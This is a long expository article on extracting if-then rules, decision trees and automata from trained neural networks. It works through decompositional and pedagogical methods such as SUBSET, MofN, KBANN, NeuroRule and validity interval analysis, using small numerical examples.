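# Extracting rules, trees and automata from neural networks: decompositional and pedagogical methods from the 1990s to transformers

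## What is rule extraction, and how are its methods classified?

Rule extraction means producing a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes. The description can be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a finite automaton, as long as a person can read it. Researchers began working on the problem in the late 1980s, and most of their methods belong to one of two families. Decompositional methods describe a network's individual units from their weights or activations, then combine these descriptions into one. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs and learn a description from them, without examining the network's internals. Researchers have recently returned to both strategies in work on transformers, the networks behind current language models.

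Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), defines the task in a way that covers both decompositional and pedagogical methods. Given a trained network and its training data, the extractor must produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. The result describes the network rather than the world, so if the network misdiagnoses a patient, a faithful description will reproduce the error.

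### Units, rules and a small example

A feedforward network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. The activations of the input units represent the features of a case, such as a patient's symptoms, and those of the output units represent the network's decision. Hidden units sit in between. A hidden or output unit multiplies each activation it receives by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant of its own, the bias:

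net input = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + bias

A threshold unit has activation 1 if its net input is positive and 0 otherwise. Trained networks of the 1990s mostly used a sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped version of the threshold, because the usual training procedure requires a differentiable function. The most common sigmoid, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net input)), equals 0.5 at a net input of zero and approaches 0 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones.

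One such unit is easy enough to read, but Craven gave several reasons why a whole network is not. Typical networks of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one feature on the output can depend on the values of the others, so nobody can judge it in isolation. And a concept that is meaningful to a human expert often corresponds to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, with each unit contributing to several such patterns.

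The target languages are much simpler. An if-then rule assigns a class when all of its conditions hold. An m-of-n rule requires only that at least m of its n conditions hold. A decision tree starts with one test on the input, and each outcome leads either to a further test or to a class. For networks that read sequences, the usual target is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it at the end. A DFA that accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

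Craven's thesis contains an example small enough to work through by hand. It is a single threshold unit with five Boolean inputs, x1 to x5. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the output y is 1 when the sum is positive. Three rules describe it completely:

- y if x1 and x2 and x3
- y if x1 and x2 and not x5
- y if x1 and x3 and not x5

The rule with conditions x1, x2 and not x5 is valid. When they hold, these inputs and the bias contribute 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the other inputs cannot lower the sum, since x3 has a positive weight and x4 has a weight of zero. The rule is also as general as possible, because no condition can be dropped. Without the condition on x5, for example, the sum could fall to −3 (with x5 true and x3 false), and the output would be 0.

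All three rules contain x1, and the rest of each rule is a pair drawn from x2, x3 and not x5. The network is therefore equivalent to "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}". To confirm this, let k be the number of those three conditions that hold. Because −4·x5 equals 4·(1 − x5) − 4, the sum is 6·x1 + 4k − 13. If x1 is true, the sum is 4k − 7, which is positive for k = 2 and k = 3 and negative for smaller k. If x1 is false, the sum is at most −1. The input x4 has no effect, and 8 of the 32 possible inputs give the output 1.

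### Motives and early history

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explaining their decisions, a motive that recurs throughout this literature. Craven gave more specific reasons. Users of a diagnostic system want to check how it reaches its conclusions before they trust it. A network may also have picked up relationships in the data that no one had noticed, and a readable version would make them available to scientists. Finally, some researchers built a network from an expert's incomplete rules, trained it on examples, and then needed to see how training had changed the rules.

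The expert-systems industry also had a practical motive for rule extraction. Expert systems reasoned from hand-written rules, and *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) described how hard it was for knowledge engineers to get those rules from human experts. Training a network on cases seemed to offer a way to avoid this difficulty.

Craven gave two reasons for extracting a decision tree from a network instead of learning one directly from the data. On some problems networks generalise better than tree learners, as several comparative studies had found, and for some tasks, such as predicting sequences, few if any symbolic learners could represent the solution at all. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, objected that learning a tree from a network means learning a second time, from a network that makes mistakes. For someone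 who only wants good rules about the data, extraction is worthwhile when the network is clearly more accurate than the alternatives. Someone who has to understand a particular network already in use still needs extraction, because a tree learned directly from the data would not explain that network.

The earliest attempts to look inside trained networks were studies of single cases. Baron recounts how Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the relationships in two matching family trees, one English and one Italian, and examined the weights into the first hidden layer. One hidden unit distinguished the nationalities, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. This was suggestive, but the analysis applied only to that problem, and researchers looked for more general methods.

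Two methods from 1988 could each be considered the first. Stephen Gallant built a medical expert system around a network whose units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments. To explain a conclusion, the program listed the units that had contributed to it, sorted them by the size of their weights, and added them one at a time to an if-then rule until the listed weights added up to more than all the rest. Doctors judged the rules "reasonable", according to Baron, who also noted that many extracted rules were irrelevant and that no one had a good measure of a rule base's quality. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant's routine. Also in 1988, Saito and Nakano, who worked on medical diagnosis too, published a method that searches through combinations of input conditions and tests each one on the network.

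Work then spread quickly. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks built out of expert knowledge, and by 1992 Giles and colleagues had extracted deterministic finite automata (DFAs) from recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one input symbol to the next. By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews and colleagues to propose a common scheme for comparing them. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a systematic review of 89 papers, shows a burst of publications in the 1990s, then a decline, and new interest in recent years.

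### The taxonomy of 1995

The scheme, often called the ADT taxonomy after its authors' initials, has five criteria.

**Form of the rules.** Andrews and colleagues called this expressive power. Propositional rules combine conditions on single features with "and", "or" and "not"; for a continuous feature, the condition is usually an interval, such as "cholesterol above 200". Fuzzy rules use graded terms like "high" and "low". Oblique rules compare a weighted sum of features with a constant. The form affects how compact and informative the rules are. Craven's five-input network can be written as three conjunctive rules with nine conditions in all, as a decision tree with six single-feature tests, or as one condition plus one m-of-n expression. It can also be written as the oblique rule y if 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 > 9, which is perfectly faithful and takes no computation to extract but only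 repeats the network's weights.

**Translucency** is the degree to which a method looks inside the network, and later surveys have mostly sorted methods by it alone. A decompositional method finds separate rules for each hidden and output unit. In Craven's example, a network has three hidden units: h1 is on if x1 and x2 are true, h2 if x2, x3 and x4 are, and h3 if x5 is. The output y is on if any hidden unit is. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives a rule for the whole network: y if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5. SUBSET and MofN, both by Towell and Shavlik, are the standard examples of decompositional methods.

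This only works if each unit behaves like a switch. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik listed this as one of two assumptions behind almost every extraction method of the time; the other was that training does not much change what a unit stands for. Suppose the five-input unit above had a logistic function instead of a threshold. Its activation would be 0.73 for inputs that bring the sum to 1, and 0.99 for those that bring it to 5. It would still obey the same rules if it were an output unit with a cut-off at 0.5, but as a hidden unit it would pass on two quite different numbers that the rules both record as "on".

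A pedagogical method avoids the assumption because it never looks at the units. Craven and Shavlik (1994), quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018), treated extraction as a learning problem in which the learner has to reproduce the network's own mapping from inputs to outputs. The network serves as an oracle. The learner can make up an input and request the network's output (a membership query) as often as it likes, which is impossible when learning from a fixed set of patient records. Thirty-two queries cover every possible input in the five-input example. With fifty Boolean inputs, full coverage would take more than 10^15 queries, so a practical method such as Craven's tree learner TREPAN has to choose its queries and generalise from the answers.

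Eclectic methods combine elements of the decompositional and pedagogical approaches. Andrews and colleagues reserved the term for techniques that use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". The usual example is DEDEC, by Tickle and colleagues, which first analyses the weights to find which inputs an output depends on and then learns rules about those inputs from examples.

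**Quality of the rules.** Researchers judge extracted rules by four measures, for which Zhou gives the usual definitions. *Fidelity* is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output, or 1 − Prob[rules(x) ≠ network(x)]. *Accuracy* is the share on which the rules give the correct output. *Consistency* means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test inputs alike. *Comprehensibility* is how easily a person can understand the rules, which in practice researchers measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

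The five-input network shows how these measures can differ. The shorter description "y if x1 and x2" disagrees with the network on 4 of the 32 inputs, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all inputs are equally likely. If x1 is always true in practice, its fidelity is only 75%, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without the input distribution. Now suppose that "x1 and x2" is the correct rule and the network has learned it imperfectly. The short description then has an accuracy of 100% and the network 87.5%, and any change that makes the description more faithful makes it less accurate. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals, and that they should drop fidelity as a criterion if they want good rules about a problem and drop accuracy if they want to understand a network.

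The size of a rule set is also an imperfect measure of how comprehensible it is. A short rule about hidden units h1 and h2 explains nothing if no one can say what they represent, and Craven pointed out that hidden units often have no identifiable meaning.

**Computational complexity.** With n Boolean features there are 3^n possible conjunctive rules, because each feature can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. The five-input example has 243 candidates, and twenty features give about 3.5 billion. Methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking every candidate. Saito and Nakano, for instance, capped the number of conditions per rule, but this sometimes led them to accept a rule that was too general. Zhou cites Golea's result that extraction is in many cases NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

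A portable method works on many kinds of network, however they were built and trained. Many early methods were not portable. Blasig's 1994 method added a penalty during training that pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3, so that each unit translated directly into one rule. Craven seems right to object that a network trained under special constraints generalises differently from an ordinary one, so if the ordinary network was the better model, its users still have no explanation of it. Purely pedagogical methods have no such limits, and TREPAN, for example, can describe any classifier that answers queries.

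### Methods that fit the classes badly

The taxonomy was developed around feedforward networks and soon proved a poor fit for recurrent ones. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended it to cover recurrent networks and other forms of explanation, including automata. Zhou explains that this required a fourth class, called compositional, because the usual way to extract a DFA was to group the network's hidden states, which are patterns across all the hidden units. This method is not strictly decompositional, since it does not describe units individually, and it is not eclectic, since it has no pedagogical element.

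Craven drew the main line in a slightly different place. In the thesis, a *global* method describes the outputs directly in terms of the inputs, and a *local* method produces a separate set of rules for each unit. This is a distinction about what the rules refer to, whereas translucency concerns the information a method uses to find them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate global with pedagogical and put decompositional and eclectic methods together under local, and for most methods that works. It fails for one by Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia, which examines the signs of the weights along every path from an input to an output. Craven counts it as global, because its rules connect inputs straight to classes, but it plainly does not treat the network as a black box. (In current work on explanation "local" has another meaning again. It refers to an explanation of the network's decision on one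 particular input.)

Validity interval analysis, which Thrun introduced in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, raises the same difficulty. It tests a proposed rule by using the weights to calculate the range of activations each unit could have if the rule's conditions held. Zhou and Al Iqbal both call it pedagogical, although it needs access to the weights. Ras and colleagues credit Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper with introducing the pedagogical approach, but Zhou lists the algorithm from that paper as eclectic. Published comparisons of "pedagogical" and "decompositional" methods therefore do not always compare the same things.

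Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, deliberately combines the two approaches. It runs the training examples through the network and records every unit's inputs and outputs. From these records it learns one small decision tree per unit, using C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. The trees are learned from inputs and outputs, as in a pedagogical method, but each describes a single unit, as in a decompositional one. HERETIC then has to substitute the trees' rules into one another, layer by layer, to express them in terms of the network's original inputs. Al Iqbal concedes that the resulting rules would be as incomprehensible as the network itself, and adds a final step that shortens them with a logic minimiser, a program for simplifying Boolean formulas.

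## How do decompositional methods turn single units into rules?

Decompositional methods extract rules for single units and then combine them. They depend on the two assumptions from the previous section, that units behave like switches and that each unit stands for something.

Towell and Shavlik (1993) explain in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that the first assumption greatly simplifies the search. If every activation is close to 0 or 1, a connection carries either its full weight or nothing, so the extractor can work with the weights alone. The signs of the weights also limit the possible rules. An input with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, so it never appears negated in a rule for "on", and an input with a negative weight appears only negated. Craven calculates that this reduces the number of candidate rules for n inputs from 3^n to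 2^n, or from 243 to 32 for the five-input unit of the previous section.

The second assumption makes the result readable, because the rules for an output unit refer to hidden units. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* reported that both assumptions held in its trained networks, but these were a special kind of network, built from rules that experts had supplied.

### SUBSET and KT

SUBSET is the most direct decompositional method. Towell and Shavlik wrote their version as a baseline for a method of their own, and modelled it on the earlier searches by Saito and Nakano and by Fu. For each hidden and output unit it does the following:

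1. Find sets of positive weights that add up to more than the bias takes away.
2. For each of these sets, find the smallest sets of negative weights that would cancel the surplus.
3. Write a rule: the unit is on if every input in the positive set is true and every cancelling set has at least one input that is false.

The five-input unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, so a positive set has to add up to more than 9. The sets {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} each reach 10, {x1, x2, x3} reaches 14, and {x2, x3} fails with 8. The first two sets exceed 9 by only 1, so an active x5, with its weight of −4, would bring them below the threshold, and they need the extra condition "not x5". The third set exceeds 9 by 5, so it doesn't need the condition. The result is the three conjunctive rules given earlier.

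Since x1 has the largest weight and its 6 is not enough, no other single input can be enough, so the search can go straight to pairs.

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) described a similar search called KT and applied it to detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT finds confirming rules and also disconfirming rules, which give conditions under which a conclusion does not hold. In the five-input example, "not y if not x1" is a disconfirming rule, because without x1 the sum is at most −1.

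The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of connections, so every practical version stops the search early. Fu limited the number of conditions in a rule, as Saito and Nakano had done. Even with at most four conditions per rule, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik rejected this limit because in one of their problems even the smallest safe value could have required examining more than 100,000 sets. They instead limited the number of sets the search could return for each unit, which gave them about 300 rules per network, though matching the network more closely would have taken many more.

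Long lists of conjunctive rules also hide simple patterns. Suppose a unit A has equal positive weights from B, C and D and a negative weight of the same size from E. SUBSET may describe A with four rules of three conditions each, which together are equivalent to "A if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Towell and Shavlik repeatedly found patterns like this in SUBSET's output and designed a method to look for them directly.

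### The six steps of MofN

MofN groups inputs with similar weights and treats them as interchangeable, so only the number of true inputs in each group matters. The extractor can then search over a few groups instead of many separate weights. Training seldom makes weights exactly equal, so suppose the five-input unit has weights of 6.1, 4.1, 3.9, 0.1 and −4.0, still with a bias of −9.

1. **Cluster.** Each weight starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. In Craven's account, closeness depends on the size of the weights and ignores their sign. So x2, x3 and x5 form one group, in which x5 counts as "not x5", while x1 and x4 stay on their own.
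2. **Average.** Every weight in a group takes the group's average size. The group of three now has weights of 4.0, 4.0 and −4.0.
3. **Eliminate.** The algorithm deletes groups that can never change whether the unit is on. Here x4 goes, because 0.1 is too small to tip the sum in any combination. A second check runs the training examples through the network and deletes any group that makes no difference to them.
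4. **Optimise the biases.** The first three steps may have changed when units switch on, so the algorithm freezes the weights and retrains only the biases. It also makes the logistic function at least five times steeper, so that units behave more like switches. In this example the old bias still works.
5. **Extract.** Each unit becomes a weighted rule. This one is "y if 6.1·x1 + 4·k > 13", where k is the number of true conditions among {x2, x3, not x5}. As before, counting "not x5" in place of x5 raises the threshold from 9 to 13.
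6. **Simplify.** The algorithm looks for the combinations of counts that exceed the threshold. If x1 is true, k = 2 is enough, and if x1 is false, even k = 3 gives only 12. The weights can therefore go, leaving "y if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}".

Many units need more than one rule. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a rule with a threshold of 10, four conditions with weights of 5.1 and three with weights of 3.5. Expressing this without weights takes three rules: two conditions from the first group; one from the first and two from the second; or all three from the second. If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN leaves it as a weighted sum that the reader has to calculate.

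MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, so it avoids SUBSET's exponential search. However, it loses some faithfulness, because averaging changes the weights and the second check in step 3 can delete a group that would have mattered for inputs unlike the training examples.

### KBANN and the DNA experiments

MofN needs weights that fall into a few clusters. Towell and Shavlik obtained them with KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), a procedure that turns an expert's rules into a network before training. Their paper *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* gives the exact settings. The rule "A if B and C and D and not E" becomes a unit with weights of 4 from B, C and D, a weight of −4 from E, and a bias of −10. If all four conditions hold, the net input is 2 and the activation is 0.88. If any of them fails, the net input is −2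 or lower and the activation is at most 0.12. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own hidden unit, and any one of these can switch on the unit for the conclusion.

KBANN then adds inputs that the rules do not mention but that an expert thinks could matter, and extra connections with weights close to zero. Every unit from the original rules therefore starts with a name, and every weight starts near 4, −4 or 0. The network is then trained on examples in the ordinary way. According to Craven, experiments showed that the weights stay fairly well clustered afterwards.

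Towell and Shavlik tested the whole procedure on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to identify promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein binds before a gene is read. They used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The fourteen starting rules came from the biological literature and required exact matches, so they identified none of the promoters. The second problem was to identify splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps when making a protein and the parts it cuts out. Here they drew 1,000 examples at random from 3,190, and the starting rules classified 61% of the 1,000 correctly. They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, with each tenth of the data serving once per run as the test set for a network trained on the rest.

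On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's. They also beat the rules from C4.5, the tree learner, and from two systems that combined the starting rules with examples without using a network. MofN's rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks themselves. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the networks were statistically indistinguishable, and SUBSET was much worse. Towell and Shavlik suggested that promoters suit m-of-n rules because a protein can bind to DNA at several points and needs only a sufficient number of them. They acknowledged that they had not shown MofN would do as well on problems without this structure.

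The rule sets also differed greatly in size. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN's sets had fewer rules than the experts' starting sets and about as many conditions. This comparison somewhat favors MofN because Towell and Shavlik counted its rules before the simplification step, which can split one rule into several. When they shortened SUBSET's promoter rules enough to print them, the rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples.

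A network trained on all 106 promoter examples had about 3,000 connections, and MofN reduced it to nine rules. One rule requires a promoter to have two binding sites, and four alternative rules define each site. One of these eight alternatives requires at least two of three listed nucleotides and rules out certain others. Five of the eight are still weighted sums with thresholds, and Towell and Shavlik called the set "somewhat murky". The rules do not use the experts' conditions on the twist of the DNA helix, and neither do those from one of the systems that revised the starting rules directly. This suggests that those conditions matter less than biologists had thought.

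On splice junctions, MofN's rules even made slightly fewer errors than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik's explanation was that the networks had overfitted to accidental patterns in the training data, and that MofN removed the weak connections that encoded them.

They tested the idea on the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks with 432 possible cases each. In one of them, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. They built networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules and kept enlarging the training set until every case was classified correctly. Training failed for seven of the fifteen damaged versions of the exactly-two rule. Where training succeeded, MofN needed fewer examples than the network to get every case right, with one exception, and it usually recovered the original rules. SUBSET, which does no pruning, usually needed more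 examples than the network.

The gain in accuracy has a cost in fidelity, because the rules can beat the network only on cases where the two disagree.

### Training networks for extraction

KBANN requires an expert's rules, and often there are none. Several researchers therefore changed the training procedure so that ordinary networks would end up in a form that was easy to translate. (Researchers have recently trained sparse transformers for a similar reason.)

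**Soft weight-sharing.** Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, encouraged the weights to form clusters during training. They adapted a method by Nowlan and Hinton, which minimises

cost = λ·E − Σi log Σj πj·pj(wi)

Here E is the error on the training examples and wi is the i-th weight. Each pj is a bell curve, πj is its share in the mixture, and λ sets how much the error counts. The second term is small when every weight lies close to the centre of some curve. Training adjusts the weights and the curves together, so the weights gather around a few values that nobody has to choose in advance. Craven and Shavlik gave each unit its own five curves, because MofN needs clusters within each unit rather than across the whole network.

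Craven's thesis reports tests on the promoter data and on NETtalk, a task about pronouncing English words. On NETtalk, the extracted rules were 83.0% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the networks and 79.9% for rules from C4.5. On promoters, the figures were 88.9%, 92.1% and 86.5%. Craven then ran MofN on networks trained without soft weight-sharing. The results on promoters were essentially the same. On NETtalk, accuracy was 83.1%, and the only clear difference was in length, which averaged 725 conditions without soft weight-sharing and 616 with it.

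This result is surprising because *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* had said that randomly initialised networks violate MofN's assumptions. MofN could evidently still produce fairly accurate rules from them. But even with soft weight-sharing, the NETtalk rules had about 35 conditions each, which few people could follow.

**Fixed weight values.** Blasig's *GDS* went further and chose the target values in advance. During training, a penalty pushes each weight towards −6, 0 or 6. Weights smaller in magnitude than a cut-off decay towards 0, and larger ones move towards 6 or −6. The cut-off starts at 1.5 and falls slowly, and by the time it is lower, most unneeded weights have already decayed. The penalty starts at zero and grows only while the classification error stays low, so the network first learns the task and then becomes translatable into rules.

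This worked very well on splice junctions. Blasig started with about 5,000 weights and biases, and only 61 weights and three hidden units remained. Three m-of-n conditions on short nucleotide patterns, and two rules that combine them, describe the entire network. The resulting network's error rate was 6.75%, against 6.77% for an ordinary network. In the second test, predicting whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months, the error was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Blasig saw the higher error as a trade-off for a compact network, but the test set contained only about 45 cases, so the difference is two or three predictions.

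Lu, Setiono and Liu's *NeuroRule* (1995) trains a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and then deletes as many connections as it can. Suppose an input of 0 or 1 reaches a hidden unit through weight w, and the hidden unit reaches an output through weight v. Deleting the first connection changes the output's net input by at most |v·w|. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the output's activation changes by at most |v·w|/4. The algorithm deletes the connection if this bound is no more than a threshold η2. An output that was within η1 of its target then stays within η1 + η2, and the classification does not change as long as that sum is below 0.5. If no connection meets the test, the algorithm deletes the one with the smallest |v·w|. It retrains the network after each round of deletions and stops when accuracy falls below a chosen level.

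NeuroRule also relaxes the on-or-off assumption. It groups each hidden unit's activations on the training data and replaces every activation with its group's average. If this hurts accuracy too much, NeuroRule repeats the grouping with narrower groups. A hidden unit can therefore have three or more levels, whereas SUBSET and MofN allow only two.

Lu and colleagues illustrated the method with 1,000 artificial records of people's age, salary and other attributes. A formula assigned each person to Group A or Group B. For example, people under 40 were in Group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000, while other salary bands applied to older people. Pruning reduced more than 350 connections to 17 and left three hidden units, with three, two and three activation levels. This gave 18 combinations of levels, few enough to list with the network's output for each. Five combinations led to Group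 A, and three rules about the hidden units covered them. The method then replaced each activation level in those rules with the input conditions that produced it. One of the resulting rules described an impossible age, so Lu and colleagues dropped it, and the remaining four were equivalent to the original formula. C4.5 needed eight rules for Group A on the same problem.

The comparison favors NeuroRule because Lu and colleagues had divided salaries into steps of 25,000 and ages into steps of ten years before training, and every boundary in the formula falls on one of these steps. C4.5 evidently had to find the boundaries itself, since its rules contain cut-offs such as 98,469. On a harder formula, NeuroRule produced five rules. Two were always right on the test data, and the other three were right for 78% to 94% of the people they assigned to Group A.

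The pruning level also matters because the rules describe the pruned networks. In these experiments, Lu and colleagues pruned until any further deletion would have reduced accuracy to below 90%, and they noted that the unpruned networks were more accurate. Setiono and Liu had more general evidence that extraction need not reduce accuracy much. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (1995), they found that their rules kept the high accuracy of the original networks and were about as numerous and as long as those from decision trees.

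Some hidden units still have too many inputs after pruning. Setiono's method (1997, *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*) trains a small new network for each of these units, with one output for each of the unit's activation levels. It prunes the new network in the same way and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few inputs. The resulting rules were reasonably compact and accurate on problems from molecular biology and signal processing, but they described a series of newly trained networks.

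Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describes a method by Ishikawa that penalises each hidden unit by its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The method starts with a strong penalty on the weights, so only the most important rules appear. It then fixes that part of the network and weakens the penalty so more rules can appear. Duch considers the method good but warns that finding a suitable initial network takes many experiments.

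### Networks made of local bumps

Andrews and Geva avoided the search by changing the units. In their networks, each hidden unit responds only to a limited region of the input space. They called this response a local bump and built it from sigmoids. Subtracting a sigmoid that rises at b from one that rises at a smaller value a gives a ridge that is close to 1 between a and b and close to 0 elsewhere. A unit with one ridge for each relevant feature is active only when all those features lie within their ranges.

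Such a unit is already a conjunctive rule. If its ridges run from 40 to 60 for age and from 75,000 to 125,000 for salary, the rule is "if age is between 40 and 60 and salary is between 75,000 and 125,000, then Group A". The extraction method, RULEX, gets the rule by reading off these ranges. Unlike SUBSET and MofN, it can handle continuous features directly.

Bumps are inefficient for other kinds of concept. The five-input example takes one threshold unit but three bumps, one for each conjunctive rule. A concept such as "at least 5 of these 10 conditions" would need 252 bumps, so an ordinary network could be much smaller.

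### Craven's objections

By 1996 Craven had concluded that decompositional methods depended too heavily on the kind of network they were given. The first complaint is that they assume units are either on or off, but hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate activations, and later layers respond to the differences.

Suppose the five-input unit is a logistic hidden unit that feeds an output unit through a weight of 6, and the output unit has a bias of −5. Of the eight inputs that the hidden unit's rules classify as "on", six give it an activation of 0.73 and two give it 0.99. An activation of 0.73 contributes about 4.4 to the output unit, too little to overcome the bias, while 0.99 contributes almost 6. The output unit is therefore on for only two inputs, but a rule set that treats the hidden unit as a switch would turn it on for all eight.

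Towell and Shavlik considered the assumption mild because a slightly modified logistic function can make units behave like switches. With a logistic function five times as steep, all eight inputs would give activations above 0.99. But the output would also be on for all eight, so the change makes the rules correct by altering the network. NeuroRule's activation levels are a better solution because they can distinguish 0.73 from 0.99.

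Craven's second objection is that a correct rule for one unit need not correspond to any feature, because networks spread features over many hidden units. KBANN reduces this problem by giving units names at the start, but does not remove it. Towell and Shavlik found that if the starting rules lack a necessary term, training changes an existing unit to make up for it. The unit then keeps its name while its meaning shifts, which could be more misleading than having no name.

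The third objection, already raised against Blasig's method, is that the specially trained network is not the one people wanted explained. Defenders of special training can reply that such networks are often just as accurate. Blasig's splice-junction network was as accurate as an ordinary one, and in the same comparison KBANN was more accurate than both, with an error of 6.32%.

Blasig's network and the ordinary one had almost the same total error but made different mistakes. On sequences without a junction, Blasig's network was wrong 6.7% of the time and the ordinary one 5.3%. Blasig's network did better on both types of junction, with error rates of 4.4% against 5.7% for one and 9.2% against 10.8% for the other. Someone free to choose a model can reasonably prefer Blasig's network and its five short rules, but those rules do not explain the ordinary network.

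## How do pedagogical methods learn rules by querying a network?

Decompositional methods have trouble mainly with hidden units, which may be only partly active and may not represent anything. Pedagogical methods avoid this problem by writing rules that relate the network's inputs directly to its outputs. The earliest of these methods proposed a rule and tested it against the whole network. TREPAN and its successors instead query the network and learn a decision tree from its outputs.

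### Proposing rules and testing them

Saito and Nakano's 1988 method searches through conjunctive rules, starting with the shortest, and caps the number of conditions per rule. With twenty Boolean features, a cap of four reduces the number of candidates from 3.5 billion to 87,441. The method also skips any combination of conditions that never occurs in the training data.

According to Craven, the method tests a candidate rule by running two inputs through the network. In the first, the features that the rule requires to be true are on and all others are off. In the second, the features that the rule requires to be false are also on. The method accepts the rule if the network predicts the class for the first input but not for the second. For the five-input unit and the rule "y if x1 and x2 and not x5", the sums are 1 and −3, so the rule passes.

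But two inputs are too few to establish a rule. Suppose a threshold unit has a weight of 6 from x1, weights of −4 from x2, x3 and x4, and a bias of −3. The unit is on only when x1 is true and the other three are false. If the search allows at most two negated conditions, it may propose "x1 and not x2 and not x3". The two test inputs give sums of 3 and −5, so the method accepts the rule. The rule is false, because an input with only x1 and x4 true satisfies it but gives a sum of −1, which leaves the unit off.

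Gallant developed a test that accepts only valid rules. It fixes the features named in the rule, lets every other input take any value from 0 to 1, and calculates the range of possible sums. For "y if x1 and x2 and not x5", the sum lies between 1 and 5, so the rule is valid. Without "not x5", the sum lies between −3 and 5, so the test rejects the rule. One calculation covers every input that meets the rule's conditions. With fifty Boolean features, a rule with three conditions covers about 140 trillion inputs, too many to run one at a time.

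If the network has hidden units, Gallant's test first calculates a range for each of them and then combines these ranges into one for the output. This treats the hidden units as independent, although they share inputs. Suppose x3 feeds two logistic hidden units, h1 with a weight of 10 and a bias of −5, and h2 with a weight of −10 and a bias of 5. Their activations sum to 1 for every value of x3. If the output unit has a weight of 2 from each and a bias of −1, its net input is always 1, and y is always on. But the test allows h1 and h2 to both be close to 0 or both close to 1, which gives the net input a range of about −1 to 3, so the test rejects a true rule.

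Thrun's validity interval analysis is less cautious because it also works backwards. It assumes that the rule is false, meaning that some input satisfies the conditions but belongs to another class, and looks for a contradiction. Every unit has an interval of activations that it could have under this assumption. For two neighbouring layers, the intervals give these constraints:

ak ≤ xk ≤ bk for each unit k in the earlier layer

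a′i ≤ Σk wik·xk + θi ≤ b′i for each unit i in the later layer

Here xk is an activation, wik a weight and θi a bias. The limits a′i and b′i are the net inputs that correspond to the ends of unit i's interval. All the constraints are linear, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. The forward phase narrows the intervals in the later layer, and the backward phase narrows the intervals in the earlier one. The method repeats both phases through all the layers. If it finds that no set of activations fits the constraints, the rule is valid because no input can break it.

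In the example with h1 and h2, assume that y is off. Then 2·h1 + 2·h2 − 1 is at most 0, so neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 0.5. The limit on h1 requires x3 to be at most 0.5, and the limit on h2 requires it to be at least 0.5, so x3 must be 0.5. But then both hidden units have an activation of 0.5 and the output's net input is 1. This contradicts the assumption, so y is always on.

Validity interval analysis can miss correct rules. It keeps a separate interval for each unit, so it cannot represent which activations occur together, and Thrun acknowledged that handling the layers one at a time made the results "overly careful". The method also needs many runs of linear programming. However, every rule it confirms is exactly true of the network, regardless of the network's size.

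Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned the geometry of a robot arm from 8,192 examples. Some joint angles would drive the arm into its table, and the rules had to separate safe positions from unsafe ones. The program started each rule from a single random position and widened the permitted ranges of the joint angles for as long as it could confirm that the rule still held. One rule set only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions.

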